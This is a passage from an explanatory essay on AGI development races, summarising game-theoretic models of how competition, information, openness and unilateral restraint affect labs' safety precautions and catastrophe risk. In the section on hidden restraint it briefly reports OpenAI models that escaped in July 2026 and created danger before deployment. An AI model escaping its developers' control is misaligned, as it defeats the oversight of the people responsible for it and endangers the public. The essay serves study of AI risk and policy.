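Fitzgerald and colleagues left out most projects that used deep learning, the technique behind today's leading models, because there were too many to assess individually and experts disagreed about whether they counted as AGI research. They warned that their picture would change substantially if AGI could come from deep learning. They also acknowledged that a small, poorly funded group might get lucky, and that some projects might be hidden. Since six of the projects on their list had been active in 2017 without any public presence, they guessed that about six more were hidden in 2020.

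### How many can afford to compete?

Cost is the main reason to expect few contenders today. *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026* (2025), a forum post, puts the price of a frontier training system at $7–11 billion. In *AI Chip Users* (2026), the research group Epoch AI names the five developers it believes have the most computing power: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company. The cost of staying in front is also rising fast. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold each year.

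Newcomers have money, though probably too little. Rosenberg and Kotite, partners at a venture capital firm, write in *The Rise of the NeoLab* that new labs led by researchers have raised more than $40 billion in total since 2024. At the forum post's prices, that would buy four to six training systems between them, with nothing left for salaries. FutureSearch, a forecasting group, estimated when six of these labs would first have a frontier model, which usually meant one of the five best in the world. Its median dates ran from April 2031 for Safe Superintelligence to June 2039 for AMI Labs. These estimates are very uncertain. The range for AMI Labs runs from September 2030 to "never", and FutureSearch had little evidence about Safe Superintelligence, which has released no models.

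The case for expecting a larger field depends on how cheaply others can follow the leaders. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training of released models. The rest paid for work such as experiments and synthetic data. A follower that learns which ideas worked can skip many of the failures. Two Chinese companies spent far less on the same kind of computing, each over about a year: MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million. Denain and Wu looked for signs that such followers put a larger share of their budgets into final training, and found them at MiniMax but not at Z.ai.

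Many followers also publish their models' weights (parameters), so anyone with enough hardware can run and modify them. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October, with a Z.ai model leading the open group. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a similar estimate of four to seven months from the British government's AI safety institute.

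These gaps are shorter than the one-year safety delay in the examples above. A leader that held back each model generation for three months would lose a four-month lead during the second delay if its followers kept up their pace. Some followers might slow down, though, because they learn from the leader's models. According to Anthropic, MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models, and a company that learns this way has less to copy when the leader stops releasing anything. The measured gaps also compare only released models, so they leave out any progress the leaders haven't released. Although catching up with last year's model is getting cheaper, overtaking the leader takes new discoveries and a great deal of hardware.

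Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that most AI computing power probably went to users other than the leading companies, so a rich newcomer or a government could in principle buy enough to enter the race. It also thought the leading companies might take a much larger share within a few years, which would make entry harder.

Open weights matter more for the unilateralist's curse than for the race to be first. If one company decided to publish a dangerous model, thousands of people could choose what to do with it, and Semafor notes that users can remove an open model's guardrails. But a closed project would probably have built something equally capable months earlier.

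The race therefore has about five main contenders, plus followers that each count as a fraction of one. With so few, the number of careful contenders affects the chance that a careful one wins more than a moderate safety delay does. Suppose the five are equally fast and the first AGI would take five years on average without safety delays. If only one is careful, it wins 20% of the time without a delay and 17% with a one-year delay. If three are careful, one of them wins 60% of the time without the delay and 55% with it.

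## Does racing make even the winner careless?

Counting careful and careless projects gives the right odds of a careful winner only if every project keeps the same precautions throughout the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models what happens when projects adjust their precautions to win. All the teams in the model want to avoid a disaster, but competition can still lead them to take a large risk of one. Many later models of race pressure build on this one.

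### The rules of the race

Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and *m*, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of precautions *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and takes precautions of 0.6, for a score of 0.3. A rival with a capability of 0.7 would lose if it took the same precautions. It can win by cutting them below 0.4, but then its AI is more than 60% likely to cause a disaster.

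Taking every precaution always lowers a team's score by one point, so *m* measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. If *m* is 1, the weakest possible team can match the strongest if it takes no precautions and the strongest takes them all. If *m* is 5, skipping precautions can't make up for a large difference in ability.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards its rivals. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The paper leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

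Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. They suggest that real teams might reach one gradually, each cutting its precautions slightly in response to the others' cuts.

### How much care the teams take

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own. All the teams face the same decision and choose the same *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its precautions by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*m*. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, a difference of *es*, so the cut gains it ε*es*/*m*. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The cost is therefore ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

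*es*/*m* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *m*/(*en*).

If *m*/(*en*) is 1 or more, every team takes complete precautions. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − *m*/(*en*). With two teams, maximum enmity and *m* = 1, the risk is 50%.

If each team knows its own capability but nobody else's, its precautions depend on how strong it is. A strong team would probably win anyway, so cutting precautions mostly adds danger to a victory it would have had. For a weak team, the same cut is more likely to make the difference between winning and losing. In equilibrium, a team with capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), or complete precautions if that comes to more than 1. Averaged over the possible winners, the risk of disaster is

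1 − *mn*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) if *m* is less than *en* − *e* + 1, and

(*en* − *e* + 1)^*n*/((*n* + 1)*m*^*n*) if it is greater.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the runner-up decides how careful the leader can be. Let Δ be the gap in capability between them. To win, the runner-up has to take precautions of just under *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's level. Winning is then worth about *s* − Δ to it, and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*. If the leader were any more careful than that, the runner-up would undercut it, so the leader stops there. If Δ is greater than *e*, the leader can afford complete precautions. The average gap between the top two teams is *m*/(*n* + 1), which gives a disaster risk of

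1 − *m*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if *m* is less than *e*.

If *m* is greater than *e*, the risk has an extra term, (*m* − *e*)^(*n* + 1)/(*e*(*n* + 1)*m*^*n*), because even a project with a very long lead can't take more than complete precautions.

For two teams, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity *e* | Range of capability *m* | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
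|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With *e* and *m* both at 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 50% to 80% if no team knows any capabilities, even its own, and from 67% to 83% if teams know their own capabilities, whether or not they know the others'. But if teams know only their own capabilities and ability matters a lot, extra teams can reduce the risk. With *e* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, it falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins against four others. If the same teams know one another's capabilities, the risk rises from 10% to 22%, because the top two of five are usually closer in capability than two teams on their own.

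### Is it better not to know?

The paper's best-known result is that information makes the race more dangerous. The abstract states this without qualification, but the formulas support only part of it. Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than having some information, because a team that knows nothing must choose the same level of care for every situation, while a team with information can take more risk when it is weak or when a rival is close.

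Letting teams know their rivals' capabilities as well as their own can lower or raise the risk. At *e* = 0.5 and *m* = 1, it lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. A quarter of the time, the leader sees that it is more than half a point ahead and takes complete precautions. If it knew only its own capability, even the strongest possible team would take only two-thirds of those precautions. Once *m* passes about 1.67, secrecy becomes safer at this level of enmity. As *m* grows, it quickly becomes rare for every team to be weak, which is the only case in which a secretive race is dangerous. Close contests between the top two teams, which make an open race dangerous, become rare more slowly.

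The journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (2016), recommends acting on the results only if they persist in more realistic models. The information result has persisted only partly. In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its advantage. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two countries and calls the importance of the score "decisiveness". At a decisiveness of 6, an advantage of 0.1 points gives a country a 65% chance of winning, and at 20 it gives 88%.

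In the main example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, with an enmity of 0.9 and *m* = 1.44, letting the countries know each other's capability was riskier than each knowing only its own when decisiveness was above about 6, and safer when it was below that. When decisiveness is low, close rivals have less reason to cut corners because luck may decide the race anyway. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in a new field and high near the finish, once researchers know what they have to do. If they are right, openness about capabilities makes a race safer early on but more dangerous near the end.

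It is hard to say which case describes today's companies. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI teams were close to complete ignorance, since they knew their own resources but not how hard AI was to build. Companies now know much more about their own progress, and they can test their rivals' released models, though not the unreleased ones. They also can't choose to forget what they know. Ignorance could also do harm that the model leaves out. The model's teams choose their precautions once, before the race, but a real company might become far more careful if it discovered that its current system was dangerous, and it can't discover that without knowing what the system is capable of.

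### The race without a careless team

In all three cases, the most capable team wins. When teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own, they all take the same precautions, so the most capable team stays ahead. When each team knows only its own capability, stronger teams take more precautions, but not enough to lose their advantage. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes as many precautions as it can without losing. In a two-team race, the winner is always at least as careful as the loser.

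The model is therefore evidence about race pressure but not about the selection effect, although people sometimes mention the two together. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which cites the model, warns that "those prepared to throw safety out the window" may finish first. That could well be true, but the model doesn't include teams that are careless by disposition.

It is easy to add one. Suppose that one team always takes complete precautions and the other never takes any. The careful team wins only if its capability is more than one point higher, which for *m* of at least 1 has probability

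(1 − 1/*m*)²/2.

The careful team never wins at *m* = 1, wins 12.5% of the time at *m* = 2, and wins 32% of the time at *m* = 5. It would win half the time if ability were all that mattered.

Disaster is certain if the careless team wins, so the risk at *m* = 5 is 68%. Even with maximum enmity, two teams that adjust their precautions to each other would run a risk of 5% or 19% at the same *m*, depending on whether they knew each other's capabilities. So one team that is always careless can be much more dangerous than race pressure between two sensible ones. If the careless team takes half the possible precautions, the result is less extreme, and the careful team wins 28% of the time at *m* = 2 and 40% at *m* = 5.

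The careful team might also take fewer precautions. If its rival's victory means certain disaster, the only good outcome is that the careful team wins and avoids disaster, which happens with probability *s*(1 − *s*/*m*)²/2. This is highest at *s* = *m*/3, or at complete precautions if *m* is 3 or more. At *m* = 2, the team should cut its precautions to two-thirds of the complete level. It then wins 22% of the time instead of 12.5%, and the chance of a good outcome rises from 12.5% to 14.8%. So even a team that feels no enmity and cares only about avoiding disaster has a reason to be less careful.

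A fully careful team should cut its precautions to two-thirds only if it is at least 90% sure that its rival is reckless. If the rival is also fully careful, the cut raises the risk of disaster from zero to 22%. The team would lose about nine times as much by wrongly suspecting its rival as it would gain by being right.

Carelessness can also come from a team's position in the race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two countries that can either pause, with no risk, or race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe. In some cases, depending on the size of the lead and how bad a catastrophe would be, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. A careful project does face a careless one in these cases, but they might swap behaviour if they swapped positions.

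### How far do the results depend on the assumptions?

In the original model, the prize goes to whichever lab finishes first. Gan lets later arrivals compete for it too. A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, which is a large advantage but far from a guarantee. Gan started from a scenario in which three racing labs have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance fell to 49% when the contest was half as sensitive to arrival dates, and to 6% when the labs all moved at the pace that was best for them as a group. These percentages depend heavily on the scenario, but they show that labs can face race pressure even when the winner doesn't take everything.

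Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a lab may have an accident during development, or a losing lab may deploy its own system later. Emery-Xu and colleagues extended the model so that the loser's precautions also affect the risk, and found that this made both sides less careful. Each side is still slowed down by all of its own precautions, but now gets only part of the benefit in safety. Suppose that neither side knows any capabilities, the highest score always wins, enmity is at its maximum and *m* is 1. If both sides' precautions count equally, each side halves them, and the risk rises from 50% to 75%.

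Rivals also don't always dislike each other equally. If capabilities are public, the leader's precautions are Δ/*e*, where *e* is the runner-up's enmity. A leader with a 0.3-point advantage can take precautions of 0.6 against a rival with an enmity of 0.5, but only 0.3 against a rival with an enmity of 1. The leader's own enmity makes no difference, so a company that would be happy to see someone else succeed may still have to race if the company behind it feels differently.

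Enmity compares losing with disaster, so it also depends on how bad a disaster would be. Suppose a team values winning at 1, losing at 0 and a disaster at −9. Losing is then one point worse than winning and a disaster is ten points worse, so the team's enmity is 0.1. Two such teams with *m* = 1 and public capabilities would run a 10% risk of disaster, compared with 67% at maximum enmity. A company that believes AGI could kill everyone should have very low enmity towards almost any rival that might build it safely. If such a company still races hard, it probably either doubts that its rivals would succeed safely or doesn't think a disaster would be so much worse than losing.

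Sharing the prize reduces enmity too. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies an agreement in which the winner donates part of any enormous profits to good causes. If two firms pledge half their profits to causes they value as much as their own success, their enmity halves. When capabilities are public, *m* = 1 and enmity starts at 1, this reduces the risk from 67% to 42%. Firms have a selfish reason to sign, since each gains from the others' caution. But they have to trust the winner to pay, and a company with the first AGI might be powerful enough to ignore a contract.

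These results depend mostly on the assumption that precautions always slow a team down. If complete precautions slow a team by half a point instead of one, the race is mathematically the same as one with *m* twice as large. For two teams with maximum enmity and *m* = 1, halving the slowdown reduces the risk from 67% to 33% if they know only their own capabilities, and to 42% if they know each other's. If precautions don't slow teams down at all, every team takes complete precautions. A lower alignment tax therefore helps against race pressure as well as the selection effect.

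Models in which labs choose their precautions only once also leave out the passage of time. Later models, such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), include it by letting firms change speed as safety research advances. Racing can reduce safety even if a lab keeps devoting the same share of its resources to precautions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety research before a more capable one replaces it. The lab then knows less about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability.

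### What should competitors share?

The information result is about knowing how capable a rival is. It doesn't cover giving the rival code or research, which changes the capabilities themselves. Bostrom discussed both kinds of openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought sharing source code and scientific ideas would narrow the gap between competitors, leaving computing power and data as the main differences between them. In the earlier model, this lowers *m*.

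Bostrom argued that a developer in a close race can't stop for six months of final safety work, or use a safety method that makes its AI much slower, without risking its lead. Openness also puts more competitors near the front, and any of them might go ahead without adequate safeguards. So publishing research can increase both race pressure and the selection effect.

Bostrom favoured openness about safety techniques, as long as it didn't reveal too much else. Outside experts may be particularly useful in safety work because developers can deceive themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. He also favoured openness about a project's goals, since rivals that expect to share the benefits have less reason to hurry. He was less sure about revealing capabilities. Citing Armstrong and colleagues, he noted that this might intensify the race, but it would also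 help governments and the public prepare.

These effects can offset each other. Suppose two companies with public capabilities and maximum enmity begin at *m* = 1.5, where the risk is 52%. Sharing their research reduces *m* to 1 and raises the risk to 67%. If they also promise to share the benefits, and the promise is believable enough to halve their enmity, the risk falls to 42%. Sharing research helps here only if it comes with a credible promise to share the benefits. Bostrom argued that such a promise isn't a real commitment if a project is free to become secretive at the critical moment.

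Safety findings are also hard to publish without revealing progress. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement warned people who could fix the software, but it also showed competitors what the model could do. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this problem. In its model, the most advanced labs lose the most if a rival speeds up, so they withhold warnings more often. But if a lab publishes only to prevent a shared accident, its warnings reduce the overall risk, even though they sometimes speed up a rival.

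Ding found no proof that Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. But OpenAI has reacted quickly to news of progress elsewhere. It says it began working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough outside the company.

Gan reaches a much more favourable conclusion about openness by assuming it is complete. If every lab publishes every capability finding immediately, no lab can get ahead, and research by one lab brings all of them closer to both the prize and the danger. In Gan's example, labs then slow down to the pace they would have chosen jointly. Bostrom's competitors share most of what they know, but one can still win by adding the last piece or running more computers. Partial openness can therefore be worse than either extreme, because it brings competitors close together while still rewarding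 whoever finishes first. Gan acknowledges that real labs fall short of complete openness because they delay releases and keep some research private.

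## Can one careful project slow its rivals?

If competition makes projects cut their precautions, a project that openly holds back might relieve some of the pressure on its rivals and let them be more careful too. Or they could use the chance to get ahead. Models of this choice have conflicting results, mainly because they are built on different assumptions about who suffers from a catastrophe, whether rivals can see that a project is being careful, and how much winning is worth.

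### Losing to a safer rival

Suppose a company values building AGI first at 1, losing the race at 0 and a catastrophe at −10. If its AGI would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, winning is worth −1.2 on average (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10), so the company would rather nobody built AGI. But if it drops out and a rival with the same 20% risk wins, the average outcome for the company is −2, so it keeps racing.

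Now suppose the rival takes enough precautions to cut its risk to 10%. Losing is then worth −1, which is better than winning, so the company should let the rival go first. If the rival's risk were 30%, losing would be worth −3, and the company would have more reason to race than at the start.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a fuller model of this kind of race. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

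The model also predicts that above a critical number of firms, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. With fewer firms, a firm gains on average from reaching AGI. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that firms race despite the expected harm because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

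In this model, if one firm convincingly commits to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its rivals slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. A cautious government project could have the same effect, even though an ordinary new competitor would make the race more dangerous.

The commitment has to be convincing because the careful firm would gain by breaking it and speeding up again once its rivals have slowed down. The rivals know this, so an announcement the firm could quietly reverse shouldn't change their plans.

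### A catastrophe that deters nobody

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which the finance researcher David Tan first circulated in December 2025, reaches a bleaker conclusion. Two players each decide when to deploy an AGI. Deploying costs *I*. The AGI is safe with probability π, in which case it is worth *V* to whoever deployed it. If it isn't safe, both players lose *D*. When the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

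- for the player that deploys first, π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- for the other player, −(1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect which position a player prefers. Each player wants to deploy first whenever *V* is greater than *I*/π, however large *D* is. But deploying has a positive expected value only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

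For example, suppose the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, deploying it costs 1 and a catastrophe costs 100. A player deploys the AGI once it is worth more than 1.25, although it would have to be worth 26.25 to justify the risk. If a catastrophe costs 1,000, the AGI would have to be worth 251.25 to justify the risk, but players still deploy it once it is worth more than 1.25.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive as long as its enemy fears retaliation, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason the country has to wait. In the AGI race, waiting doesn't protect a player from its rival's mistakes.

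This result depends on two strong assumptions. One is that if a player waits, its rival deploys immediately. Suppose instead there is a 10% chance that the rival also waits, in which case nobody gains or loses. Deploying now then creates danger that might not have existed otherwise, and the player will deploy only if AGI is worth more than 3.75. If the chance is 50%, AGI has to be worth more than 13.75. The size of the catastrophe matters again, because waiting might prevent it.

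The other assumption is that both players' AGIs are equally dangerous. If a player thinks its own would be safer, it has an extra reason to hurry, worth *D* times the difference in the probability of safety, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". Conversely, if a player thinks its rival's AGI is just one percentage point safer, the value at which it deploys doubles from 1.25 to 2.5. So even in this model a careful project can slow a rival, provided the rival accepts that its own AGI is more dangerous. Tan's examples suggest that this is rare. He argues that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk have each justified competing by a belief that they would handle safety better than others.

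### When restraint has to be mutual

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that the risk of a shared catastrophe can deter racing, but only if each side expects the other to hold back. The report, written for RAND, an American research organisation, models two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. Finishing first is worth *A* and finishing second is worth *B*. If only one country accelerates, the other's chance of finishing first is *x*, which is less than half.

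A country that accelerates while the other holds back therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this is more than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, each does better by accelerating, even though both would prefer that neither did. If it is less than *c*, neither country wants to be the first to accelerate.

Suppose that being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2 and *x* is 25%. Accelerating then gains a country 25% of the difference, which is 2. If the danger lowers each country's payoff by 1, both accelerate. If it lowers each payoff by 3, both can hold back, and neither has a reason to accelerate.

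But one country's restraint achieves nothing here if the other accelerates anyway. The full loss of 3 is then certain, so accelerating too adds no danger and still gains 2. Tan found the same cancellation. The two models differ on deterrence because Tan starts with a race already under way, while Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose before it begins.

Abraham and colleagues note that the countries' strategies could change without the assumption that one accelerating country creates all the danger. For instance, if each accelerating country added 2.5 to the shared harm, a country would do best to hold back whatever its rival did, because accelerating would gain it only 2.

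### A leader that waits

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can watch each other and respond. Each can change its speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed, slower than a racing firm's. There is no danger as long as neither firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle. Once the leading firm passes that threshold, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits.

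A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Suppose that progress at full speed raises a firm's profits by 10% a year and lowers its rival's by 6%, and that safety knowledge advances at half that speed. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety knowledge, each gains an extra 5% a year from its own progress and loses an extra 3% from its rival's, so each ends up 2% a year better off than if both had kept pace. But if only one firm keeps pace while its rival races, it gives up the full 5%.

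These two figures determine what can happen when the annual risk beyond the threshold is constant:

| Annual risk of disaster beyond the threshold | Possible outcomes when the firms are level |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | Both race |
| 2% to 5% | Both race, or both keep pace with safety |
| Above 5% | Both keep pace with safety; racing regardless of position is no longer an equilibrium |

In general, the cutoffs are (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, where α is the growth in profits from a firm's own progress, β is the loss from its rival's progress, and *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, which makes restraint easier to sustain.

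When one firm is ahead, it may pause, but the follower races until it catches up. Both firms then advance only as fast as safety does, after waiting for safety to catch up if necessary. The leader's pause doesn't slow its rival at first, and the leader loses its whole lead. The pause still reduces the danger, because the danger depends only on the more capable firm's position relative to safety.

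At intermediate risk, a careful leader's pause can succeed or fail depending on what its rival does after catching up, even with the same technology and risk. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader starts with a small lead at the edge of the safe zone and slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both stay safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader gets a short period of safety, loses its lead and earns about 1.5% less than it would have by racing all along.

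Even in the pacing equilibrium, the leader keeps racing if its AI is already far ahead of safety research, because a pause would take too long and its existing system would remain dangerous throughout. A third firm that always raced would also end the pacing once it took the lead. The model doesn't include a firm that is more careful by disposition, or one that speeds up safety research by funding more of it.

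### Restraint that rivals can't see

Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens when a firm's new models stay hidden until it deploys them. A firm could promise not to let its models get ahead of safety but race in secret, and its rival would find out only at deployment. The length of this delay matters only at intermediate risk, where restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough. At low risk the firms race regardless, and at high risk they can sustain restraint even with a long delay.

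With the growth rates above and firms that discount future profits at 10% a year, a 3% annual risk allows a delay of up to 4.8 years in catching a firm that cheats. At 2.2%, only slightly above the lower cutoff, the limit is about ten months. A firm is more tempted to cheat when the danger barely outweighs the benefit of racing, so its rival has to be able to catch it sooner.

These figures may be too optimistic because the model assumes that a hidden system creates no danger before deployment. The OpenAI models that escaped in July 2026 created danger before they were deployed. A company might therefore need to know what its rivals are running internally as well as what they have released.

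Abraham and colleagues also conclude that countries need a way to verify restraint, because in every version of their game a country accelerates if it believes its rival will. Tan expects monitoring to help early in a race but possibly do harm at the end. A leader that can confirm its rival is years away has time to be careful. But a rival that sees it is about to lose might deploy an unsafe system in a last attempt to win.

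Rivals can observe some kinds of restraint more easily than others. They would notice if a company released nothing for a year, but would not know whether it had spent that time on safety research or on building a more capable model.

### Near and distant finish lines

Restraint is also easier to sustain when a project can earn plenty without winning. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who earn revenue in every round of a race and a large prize for completing the last one. Safe developers pay for precautions, while unsafe ones move faster but may lose everything they have earned in a setback. Others may also catch unsafe developers and refuse their products. Over time, developers tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more, rather than working out the best response to a rival.

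When the finish line is near, the prize matters far more than the revenue. If unsafe developers move *s* times as fast as safe ones, the group does better with everyone safe if the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/*s*. But an unsafe developer beats a safe one to the prize, so safe behaviour spreads only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers would earn more if they were all safe, but most end up unsafe.

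Han and colleagues also included developers who begin safely and then copy whatever their opponent did in the previous round. In a short race, this threat of retaliation barely affects the outcome. In a long race, where revenue matters more than the prize, it helps safe behaviour survive even when unsafe developers are unlikely to be caught.

The same paper provides some evidence for the selection effect. When more than two developers compete in a short race, safe behaviour no longer reliably spreads by itself at any level of risk. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, and that developer wins.

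In the main version of this model, a setback harms only the developer that caused it. Han and colleagues found that sharing the harm among competitors doesn't change the results for short races. In the model, a safe developer that loses such a race has little left for a disaster to destroy. The model would therefore poorly describe a catastrophe that killed people or ruined the economy, since developers that had lost the race could still be badly harmed.

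How close AGI is matters in a similar way when Abraham and colleagues let countries earn returns while it is still in development. In their prisoner's dilemma with the numbers above, accelerating brings a country a gain of 2 and a loss of 1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, both countries can hold back as long as normal development earns at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, the difference has to be nine times as large. Countries that hold back while AGI seems distant could therefore stop doing so as it gets closer.

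Tan proposes reducing the advantage of going first by sharing the prize. In the example where the harm from a catastrophe is set at 100, the loser would need about 49% of the prize for the players to wait as long as would be best for them jointly. But a smaller advantage could make firms wait too long. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a large first-mover advantage can cause firms to deploy too early, but that firms may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiments without having to run their own.

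One careful developer can have much more influence if others imitate it. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts a version of Han's model on networks in which a few developers compete with very many others. In a long race, making the best-connected developer always act safely usually led all 1,000 developers to act safely. In short races, making a small number of well-connected developers always act safely also greatly reduced unsafe behaviour.

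The well-connected developers had this influence because they took part in more races and earned more, so others copied them. The effect largely disappeared when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of connections. It also depends on some developers having many more competitors than others. Today's five or so leading companies all compete with one another, a pattern much closer to the networks where the effect was absent.

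### How much one lab achieves alone

Gan also used the model in which labs share the danger of a catastrophe to calculate what would happen if one of three equal labs held back. In this model, each lab chooses what fraction of its computing power to use for making its AI systems more capable.

The inputs, including the 75% risk when all three labs race, are assumptions about a scenario, not estimates for real labs. Gan took the 75% figure and the 18-month takeoff at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the competition so that three racing labs would choose full speed, which means spending half their computing power on capability research.

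If a common rule set the best pace for the labs as a group, the risk would fall to about 6% and takeoff would stretch to 69 months. The labs would spend only 0.06% of their computing power on capability research, nearly stopping it. If they would accept at most a year's delay, the risk would still be 47%.

A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger 33 times as much as the labs would require if they decided together. Most of this difference comes from the contest for the prize, and some comes from each lab counting only a third of the danger its own speed creates.

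The table shows what happens when one lab holds back and the other two respond. Its last column follows from Gan's formulas and assumes no catastrophe occurs.

| Careful lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if all three do | Careful lab's chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% | 33% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |
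| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |

Even if one lab halts almost completely, risk falls by only 27% as much as it would if all three labs followed the same rule. Most of that reduction comes from the careful lab no longer creating much danger itself. If its rivals hadn't responded, the risk would still have fallen from 75% to about 61%, and their response lowers it by only four more percentage points. The rivals cut their research share by almost a third, but this delays them by just two months, because computing power keeps growing and doubling it doesn't double the speed of research.

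If one lab slows down, its rivals might speed up. When one of three labs drops back, the other two compete more closely, so each month of lead shifts their odds more. But each also has a better chance of winning the prize, and so more to lose in a catastrophe. In Gan's model, when there are only two labs, the rival always responds to a small act of restraint by slowing down. With three labs, the rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would have without it. With four, it has to be worth more than eight times as much.

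Requiring labs to do more safety work doesn't remove the pressure either. If every lab has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the racing labs raise their research share from 50% to 75%. The risk falls to 54%, but it would be 4.1% if the labs did the same safety work under a common rule on speed. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026 to leave the race as fast as before, because it covers safety audits but not speed.

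One lab's restraint helps so much less than a common rule partly because all three labs go through takeoff, whoever gets the prize, so a careful lab can't protect the others by winning. In the example at the start, only the winner could cause a catastrophe, so a careful lab's victory made everyone safer.

Even then, the careful rival has to be likely to win. Suppose the company that expects −1.2 from winning has two rivals, one with a 10% risk and one with a 20% risk. The company would rather lose only if the safer rival would win at least 80% of the races the company loses. If the safer rival slows down so much that it can't win, losing means a 20% risk again, and the company has its original reason to race.

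## What do people do in simulated races?

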